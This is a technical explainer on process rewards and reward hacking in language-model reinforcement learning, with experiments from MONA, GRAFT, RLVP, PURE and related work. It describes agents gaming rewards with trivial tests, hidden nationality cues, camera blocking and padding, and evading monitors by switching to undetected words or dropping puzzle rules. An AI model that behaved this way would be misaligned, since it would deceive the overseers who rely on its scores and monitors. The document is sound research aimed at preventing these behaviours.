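Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that removes this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward for this step + expected reward for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

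reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, a person or a model, predicts how useful the step will be without seeing its consequences. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds convincing.

In one of the team's test environments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover, and the program's score depends on how many of those tests it passes. With invented numbers, the agent's choice might look like this:

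| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct but trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, so it favours trivial tests. MONA gives that step a reward of 1.0 whether or not the tests are trivial, so trivial tests have no advantage.

The researchers ran each method ten times with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the results matched this prediction. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both agents received the same step rewards, so scoring the steps did not by itself prevent the failure.

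In a second environment, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone and base its decisions on that tone. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

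Neither agent triggered the monitor, so its score couldn't distinguish them. The penalty probably didn't cause the hiding, though. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still concealed it. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but agents that optimised over one step with good approval did not. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, which brought it closer to the horizon at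 which it began to cheat. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon between the two at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

### What MONA assumes about the overseer

MONA's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't have to detect a harmful plan, but the overseer still has to judge individual steps well. If a single harmful step looks good to the overseer, MONA reinforces it, just as training on any other reward would. In the programming task, for example, MONA would not prevent the agent from writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, because that takes only one step.

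Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage. This is hard to do for an agent with command-line access, because a single command can delete a database.

The approval also has to come from foresight. In one version of the loan task, the team had a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and based the approval on the result. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. A PRM that scores steps by the success of sampled continuations works in much the same way, so MONA's safety argument doesn't cover it.

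Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult a better predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why they expected it to do well. The method that depends most on outcomes is to watch the whole attempt and reward each step by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

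MONA gives up some capability in return for safety. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those models. They recommended it for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the advice against using it. MONA removes only the incentive to cheat that comes from the stage of training where it is applied, so a model that already tends to cheat may keep cheating.

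The Camera Dropbox experiments calculated approval from a policy that already did the task properly, but real overseers have no such policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this perfect approval with the predictions of two small classifiers. Each step's approval was the predicted chance of the intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
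|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent neither cheated nor succeeded in about 88% of attempts. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera first. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and longer training might have produced either competence or cheating. The classifiers had also learned from examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise cheating.

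### Observed reward and hidden safety

To see whether training has made an agent less safe, a developer needs a measure of safety that the agent isn't trained on. The *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small puzzles that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, include such a measure. In the puzzles about flawed rewards, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted all nine puzzles into text and gave them to language models. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but not the goal.

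The table shows the average rewards of two models that were not trained on the puzzles. Each puzzle has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Puzzle | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
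| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a dangerous area, and the observed reward penalises the agent for taking it if a supervisor is present but not otherwise. The models took the short route in both cases, so their observed reward was about twice their hidden reward. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to sail round a circuit and earns points for crossing arrows. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth over one arrow, even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed the laps.

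Safe Interruptibility tests whether an agent allows people to switch it off. The route to the goal crosses a square where they might do so, and the agent can press a button that prevents it. The Qwen model earned a high hidden reward of 41.3, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. It moved onto the square, was switched off, and concluded that it had collected the object. A good safety score can therefore come from a misunderstanding and may disappear once the model understands the situation better. Reading a sample of attempts helps catch such cases.

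The prompts withheld the goal, so some of these failures may reflect confusion about the task. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. The model's hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking version had reached without being told. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause, but the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The models are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

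Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Training raised the observed reward, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models already being able to earn some reward before training, which led them to settle on the first strategy that worked and never discover the safe one. The problem persisted in larger models, and neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a training term that kept the model's choices varied solved it.

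Finer credit assignment didn't solve the problem either. This matters for process rewards because finer credit is much of what they offer, and more detailed feedback can't teach an agent to avoid harm that the reward ignores. The evidence for a widening gap is fairly narrow, though, because only two of the four training puzzles, Absent Supervisor and Boat Race, could show one. In the other two, the observed and hidden rewards are identical by design.

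A developer can apply the same idea to a real agent by keeping at least one safety check out of training. The developer should run this check on the untrained model, the outcome-only baseline and the policy trained with the process reward. Serious harm is usually rare, so the check needs many attempts. If a policy does serious harm once in 200 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 61% chance of finding none. It takes about 300 attempts without harm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

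### Penalising harmful steps

A process reward can also target harm directly. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi argue that software is much better at detecting bad actions than at recognising progress. For example, software can use a fixed rule to check whether a command deletes a database, but not whether reading one more file will help repair a program. They therefore keep the outcome reward, subtract a penalty at the action that breaks a rule, and add a small credit when the agent does what a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The rules cover behaviour that doesn't determine whether the task succeeds, so the agent would never learn it from the outcome reward alone.

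Their full method starts with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, normalises the outcome and step signals separately, and phases out the step signal once violations are rare. The researchers first tried it on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents trained on outcomes alone learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the full method, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters broke no rules in almost all attempts, and their success rate remained high.

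For a harder test, the researchers used TerminalBench, where the agent runs real commands in an isolated computer system and the rules flag destructive ones. They trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward, and the table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
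| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%. Violations per productive action also fell, from roughly 0.9 to 0.05, so the agent did not achieve this by doing less. This is strong evidence that penalties can reduce the specific actions they target.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the downsides of penalties. The difference in task success is well within the variation between runs, but both agents failed about nine tasks in ten. At that level, a penalty that would make a capable agent overcautious could go unnoticed. The same rules apparently determined both the penalty and the count of violations, so the experiment also can't show whether the agent did more harm of kinds the rules don't cover.

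### The inaction trap

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so if the reward consists only of the penalty, doing nothing is the best policy. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. An outcome reward normally prevents it by making useful work worth the risk of a penalty. But in groups where every attempt fails, only the penalty affects the update, and it favours whichever attempt broke the fewest rules, which on hard tasks may be the one that did the least.

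Their four design rules aim to keep an agent out of this trap.

| Design rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Penalise specific actions that software can check, never a lack of progress | The agent avoids unproductive steps by taking no steps |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act | The agent stops attempting the task |
| Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action | The agent learns what to avoid but not what to do, and training becomes slower and less stable |
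| Make sure that the agent can discover the compliant action and can't fake it | The credit never applies, or the agent earns it without complying |

In one experiment, an agent had to edit a protected file, but the edit took effect only if the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. Otherwise, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt explained the rule. Rewards couldn't strengthen a step that never occurred, so every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After the researchers added a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on all the test tasks.

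Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They compared five process signals, with three runs each, to find out which ones lead to the inaction trap.

| Process signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Kept succeeding in all three runs |
| Credit for reducing what remains to be proved | Kept succeeding in all three runs |
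| The same credit, paid only if the proof is eventually completed | Kept succeeding in all three runs, with the most consistent results |
| Penalty for steps that cause an error, with no other reward | Collapsed to almost no successes in all three runs |
| Penalty for errors and credit for progress | Collapsed in two runs and reached 100% success in one |

The three signals that survived in every run only gave credit. The penalty failed because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. It was also a poor choice for this task, since finding a proof usually involves trying steps that don't work, and a failed step does no harm, unlike deleting a database. Adding a credit made recovery possible but not reliable.

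Survival is a low standard, however. A model can earn credit for valid steps by adding valid but useless ones. This weakness didn't cause a collapse in three runs of limited length, but the signal may still be unsafe to optimise for longer. The results also varied so much that the researchers report only which signals survived, not how large the differences were.

Credit for measurable progress helped in other runs on the same kind of problem. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training with the credit and 7.0 without it. At 30 billion parameters, training became unstable in three of five runs without the credit and in none with it. The credit is useless if the model never makes partial progress. In 156 attempts at software repair, a 30-billion-parameter model never passed a hidden test, so every attempt would have received the same credit.

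When the researchers instead rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for good habits in software repair, such as running tests, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the model still solved essentially none of the problems. Part of the increase in productive actions was automatic because the model was rewarded for them directly, although the repeated errors and untested edits that the reward penalised also became rarer.

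Penalties can also reduce success when the rules don't fit the task. In simulated airline requests, the main difficulty is working out which permitted change the customer wants. General rules about checking before acting led the agent to stop making changes altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this, but the agent's average training reward rose only to 0.35, compared with 0.50 for training on outcomes alone.

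### When the detector makes mistakes

The rules in these experiments detect exactly what they describe, but for many kinds of harm, a developer has only a monitor that misses some cases and raises false alarms in others.

Even a few false alarms may make a penalty ineffective. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced an exact rule with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken the rule. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. The agent trained with the exact rule averaged 0.38 violations per attempt, while the agent trained with the judge averaged 0.94 and never succeeded at the task. With the exact rule, average success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which means that one run succeeded completely and two failed completely. The comparison therefore supports exact rules less strongly than the researchers suggest when they describe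 the exact rule as decisive in every run.

Missed cases are a greater danger to safety, because training can move the agent towards them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a very small model that answers simple questions. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also received 0.1 for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor flagged the first three words but not "indeed". When the team penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. The monitor then flagged nothing, although the model was still receiving the unintended reward.

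The same problem can arise in larger models. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can lead it to keep misbehaving in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the same project, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor can be useful early in training but miss reward hacking later. A drop in alarms is therefore poor evidence of safety if the alarms also determine the reward. People should regularly review a random sample of the attempts that the monitor passed.

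### Learning the bad behaviour, then removing it

Ward and colleagues propose gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), which leaves the reward unchanged and instead uses an imperfect monitor to decide which parameters learn from each attempt.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active when the model attempts the training tasks. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, both adapters learn from it. If it does, only the forget adapter learns, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, which should also remove the bad behaviour. To prepare for this, the model also trains with the retain adapter alone on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat. The monitor's verdict never changes the reward, so avoiding detection earns the model no extra reward.

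The main test used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the code that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the tests, dropping a rule of the puzzle or replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor detected cheating only when the model replaced the tests with ones that always pass.

With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using the trick that the monitor could detect and instead removed a rule of the puzzle in about 26% of attempts, while the monitor reported no cheating. The size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher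 than before training, similar to the best of the other methods.

To check that the monitor was responsible, the team also trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. That model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

More surprisingly, GRAFT also prevented kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. In the number puzzle, this is probably because the complete model was already earning its reward with the detectable trick and had little to gain from finding another. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked when the model learned from a fixed set of examples. The researchers suggest that the forget adapter may also absorb part of what the model learns from undetected cheating, but they call their evidence for this weak.

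In the experiment with fixed examples, the team trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models' programming work. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and the monitor labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The untrained model cheated in about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained only on honest examples. Refusing to cheat when instructed to isn't always desirable, however. The result was also less clear with an ordinary prompt, where most methods led to cheating in fewer than about 5% of tasks. The team did only one training run for each method.

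GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does, partly because the forget adapter can learn useful skills that are lost when the developer deletes it. If the complete model starts cheating in every attempt, training has no honest work to learn from. And if the detected and undetected forms of cheating have little in common, deleting the forget adapter may leave the undetected form in place.

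Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments used only single-turn tasks and simple monitors, not language models acting as judges. They also chose environments where penalties were known to produce undetected cheating, so the results don't show how often that happens in practice. A developer with several monitors could use the reliable ones for penalties and those with suspected blind spots to decide which parameters learn.

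## Changing how the process reward is paid

A process reward that fails the checks on outcomes, authority or safety may still carry useful information. In many of the failures so far, training added up the step scores, so an agent could increase its reward by taking more steps. Lowering the process reward's weight partway through training, as the film-editing team did, limits how long the agent can benefit from this. A developer can also keep the scorer but change how training converts its scores into reward, so that credit for good-looking steps can't outweigh the result.

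### Credit that the agent has to give back

The imaginary agent that repairs a program in ten turns earned a point for each check and kept it. Potential-based shaping takes such points back when the attempt ends. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every situation a value. A step from situation s to situation s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, as is common for language models, the rewards for a whole attempt add up to

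[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If Φ is zero at every ending, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all attempts at a task. With a smaller γ, the same potentials cancel in the discounted sum.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding a potential-based shaping reward never changes which policy is best. No other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the developer knows more about the environment. This fits the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, under which an informative process reward is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does. Potential-based shaping meets that condition because it adds the same amount to every policy's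 total.

In the ten-turn example, let Φ be λ times the number of checks so far, and zero once the attempt is over. Each check earns λ, and the last turn subtracts everything the agent has earned from checks. The table shows the total reward for three plans at λ = 0.1, ignoring the tiny penalty for turns.

| Plan | Chance of success | Agent keeps the points | Every ending takes them back | Only submission takes them back |
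|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks, then submit | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nine checks, then submit | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ten checks, no submission | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the points are subtracted at every ending, the plans with two and nine checks differ only in the penalty for turns, so two checks is again the best plan at any λ.

The last column shows an easy mistake, which is to have the program treat running out of turns as an interruption instead of an ending. The agent can then keep its ten points by never submitting, and this becomes the best plan once λ exceeds about 0.08. With ordinary points, λ had to exceed 0.8. Faulty shaping can therefore be more dangerous than no shaping. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general problem, which is that cutting attempts off at a fixed length,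 as most training does, biases shaping.

### The same best policy, but not always faster learning

The guarantee concerns the policy that training would reach with unlimited time. It doesn't promise that a real run will get there sooner.

Under GRPO with one total reward per rollout, potential-based shaping has no effect. Every rollout in a group starts from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same constant to each, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. Shaping matters only if the algorithm gives each step its own credit, usually the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. For a step taken in state s, shaping contributes −Φ(s) to that sum.

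This can be useful, for example when Φ(s) is the chance of success from s. Each step's credit is then the outcome minus the chance of success before the step. A success earns only 0.1 from a position with a 0.9 chance, but 0.8 from one with a 0.2 chance. Updates become less noisy because the agent gets little credit for wins that were already likely.

But −Φ(s) doesn't depend on what the agent does in s. If the policy can't solve a task at all, shaping doesn't push it in any particular direction on average, so it doesn't help on the tasks where developers most want a process reward. Algorithms that learn from the next reward plus an estimate of what follows do get immediate guidance from shaping. For learners that store value estimates, Wiewiora (2011) proved that shaping produces the same updates as building the potential into the initial estimates. Shaping therefore amounts to a first guess,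 which speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good it is.

For this reason, Canonaco and colleagues call the choice of potential critical. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that earlier reports of faster learning came mostly from grids and other small problems. Most successful work in robotics has used ordinary bonuses that lack the guarantee.

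### Shaping the scores of a PRM

A PRM's step scores usually don't have the form of a potential difference. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods of converting them to that form.

Generalized reward matching (GRM) subtracts the attempt's average score from each of its steps:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄

Subtracting the mean from scores of 1, 1 and −1 gives 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, which add up to zero, so the process reward can't change any attempt's total reward. The proof requires a discount factor of 1 (γ = 1).

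Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) adjusts scores only where they could change which attempt scores highest. Let M be the highest PRM total available from a given point, or zero if that is larger. ADOPS raises successful attempts to M and keeps failed ones just below M + 1. Success earns another 1, so every successful attempt totals at least M + 1, more than any failed one. The method requires completed attempts, an outcome reward of 0 or 1, and an environment in which the next situation depends entirely on what the model writes. The last condition holds when a model writes out a solution, but not when it acts as an agent on a live website.

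Forbes and colleagues applied both methods to about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, with each line labelled +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions would earn the highest total reward. The percentages are shares of all solutions, 52.2% of which were correct.

| Reward | Correct solutions below the top | Wrong solutions at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome plus original step labels | 44.8% | 3.2% |
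| Outcome plus differences between successive steps | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| Outcome plus GRM | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome plus ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The 44.8% overstates the danger, because it includes correct solutions that earned less than another correct solution. The 3.2% is a better measure of how often the reward would favour a failed solution. The zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the step rewards under GRM always add up to zero. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether either method improves one.

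In training, GRM has no effect if each rollout receives one total, just like a potential. If each step receives the sum of later rewards, GRM's guarantee no longer applies, because a later step changes the average and so changes what earlier steps earned. Suppose the ten-turn agent has made two checks, with 1 point per check, 0 for submitting and λ = 1. Submitting now gives a remaining reward of 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13, while making seven more checks and then submitting gives 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.6. Step-by-step credit therefore favours nine checks again, although the two complete attempts have equal totals. A true potential avoids this problem because it subtracts the same amount from both continuations.

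### Paying for the worst step

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) carried this idea into training in *Stop Summation*. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of later scores with their minimum. If w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

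Steps after the lowest-scoring step get no reward because they can't change the minimum score. For example, if a process reward model (PRM) scores two planning steps and three solution steps, and the fourth step is wrong and scores lowest, the fifth step gets no reward.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 2. Planning | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
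| 3. Solution | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 4. Solution, wrong | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 5. Solution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards planning and discourages the wrong solution step, so a policy can increase its reward by planning without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Taking the minimum score instead keeps the reward within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

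In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. The team used T = 0.1.

They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The outcome-only runs had reference answers for every problem, and the combined runs had them for only a tenth. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

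| Training reward | Math model, 7B | General model, 7B | Math model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Outcome only | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| PRM only, minimum | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| PRM and 10% of outcomes, minimum | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Training with the sum of the process rewards collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, well below the untrained model's. When the minimum was used instead, the runs with a PRM matched the accuracy of outcome-only training on one benchmark in about 30% of the steps.

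This is good evidence for process rewards when reference answers are scarce, but the headline figure of 53.3% depends heavily on one set of 40 competition problems, where the combined run scored 82.5% and the outcome-only run 60.0%. Without that set, the 7-billion-parameter math model averages 46.0% in the combined run and 45.3% in the outcome-only run, while the gap for the other two models stays at about 3.5 points. The researchers also reported the best saved version of each policy, which a developer with only PRM scores couldn't have identified.

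The choice of version matters because the minimum only delayed reward hacking. In every run that used the PRM alone, the policy eventually gamed it. In one run, the process reward kept rising after training step 270 while correct answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on the lowest step score learned similar behavior, because adding a step to a solution can never raise the minimum. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a greeting can't reflect the lack of a solution after it.

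A small change to the baseline caused another failure. When the team compared each step's score with the average step score in other rollouts, solutions with many steps were penalized, and the model put its whole answer into one very long step.

Reference answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse into empty answers. But when the team doubled the weight of the process reward, another run collapsed at step 365. A few long, repetitive solutions had ended in correct answers and received full outcome rewards, and within five updates repetition dominated the model's solutions. Giving repetitive solutions an outcome reward of zero barely helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

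### Clipping scores and paying differences

Before PURE, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had also tried to stop policies from piling up steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, they added PRM scores to an outcome reward and found that a small model learned to write endless trivial steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such solution received 146 points, while a correct answer was worth 5. Any step with a positive score increased the total, even if the score was only 0.12.

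They tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.5, a step with a score of 0.98 earns nothing and a step with 0.12 loses 0.38, so padding with poor steps no longer pays. Delta pays the difference between each step's score and the next one's:

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

Each step's process reward is its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step receives its full score and the last step receives nothing. For any step k before the last, the process rewards from that step onwards add up to its own score, rₖ, so later steps can't add to an earlier step's credit.

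The team trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on the MATH benchmark of competition-style problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.90% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% |
| Outcome and PRM scores | 11.16% (after the first of five passes) |
| Outcome and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Outcome and differences | 30.68% |
| Outcome with both remedies | 31.44% |

The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but the evidence that the PRM helped is much weaker. The best result is only 0.86 points above outcome-only training, a gap that sampling error alone could produce on 5,000 test problems.

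Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. Summed from any step onward, shaping rewards come to −Φ(s), which depends only on the state before that step, while Delta's rewards come to the score of the step the model has just written, which the model can influence. The total for a solution is therefore the first step's score plus the outcome reward. With labels of +1 and −1 and an outcome reward of 1, a wrong solution with an approved first line earns 1, and a correct solution with a rejected first line earns 0. This is how wrong solutions could rank highest in the test by Forbes and colleagues. Clip's weakness is that a solution can earn at most zero from it, which the model can achieve by writing very little.

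### Paying only when the task succeeds

Limits on the sum don't help if the agent collects the available credit and then stops. Verma (2026) describes this problem for web agents in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors. If filling in a field earns a reward by itself, the agent learns to fill in fields and never submits the form. Verma gives no measurements for this.

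The book does give numbers for a search agent. Its reward was a weighted sum of answer quality, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and invalid actions. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the other terms by a gate that depends on the answer:

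reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms)

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking, and a comparison run without it did not collapse but performed worse.

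The gate also switches off penalties when the answer is wrong, so a failed attempt can contain any number of invalid or forbidden actions without being penalized. Penalties on forbidden steps therefore belong outside the gate. Penalties inside it need a limit, because if the other terms add up to less than about −1.37, a perfect answer receives a lower reward than a worthless one. A gate also doesn't stop gaming among successful attempts. Alibaba's critique-writing models, for example, increased their reward for correct choices by repeating themselves.

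A hard gate gives process credit only after complete success. Its more basic problem is that when all rollouts in a group fail, it multiplies every process score by zero, so the process reward provides no training signal on the tasks the developer added it for.

Verma suggests dividing the rewards into three classes. Rewards and penalties for valid format, safety and avoiding loops always apply. Rewards for progress apply when a program confirms a real change, such as a field containing the right value, and not just that the agent clicked on the field. Rewards for efficiency and a tidy route apply only after success or confirmed progress.

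*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a way to measure confirmed progress in simulated websites. The environment checks its own records against a list of conditions for the task, such as having created the right entry, and calculates

Ψ(s) = (total weight of the conditions met) / (total weight of all conditions)

The agent earns the net increase in Ψ, plus a reward for success, minus a penalty for actions the site rejects and a small penalty for each step. Filling in the same field again earns nothing, and clearing it loses the credit. But unless Ψ returns to zero at the end, an agent that completes the form and never submits it keeps most of the progress reward. Letting the agent keep that reward is safe only if submitting is worth more than anything else it could do with its remaining turns.

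### Using process scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) reversed the usual gate in *VeriGate*. If a group contains both successes and failures, training uses ordinary GRPO on the outcomes and ignores the PRM. If every rollout succeeds, there is no reward signal. Only if every rollout fails does the PRM take over. Each step then receives the sum of its own and all later scores, c, and its advantage is

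A = (c − mean of c over all steps in the group) / standard deviation of c

The team trained Qwen2.5 models on competition-style mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the problems in one dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. These problems gave the PRM many chances to affect training, because a reward based only on the final answer would score every failed attempt the same. The table gives that model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

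| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 24.8% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, always | 10.0% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, only when all fail | 26.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, only when all fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate mattered more than how credit was assigned. It turned a very harmful reward into a slightly helpful one without changing the PRM. VeriGate beat outcome-only training by about 3.0 points here and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports these gains as about 20% and 12% by averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from one set of competition problems. A corrected version of outcome-only GRPO reached 26.6%.

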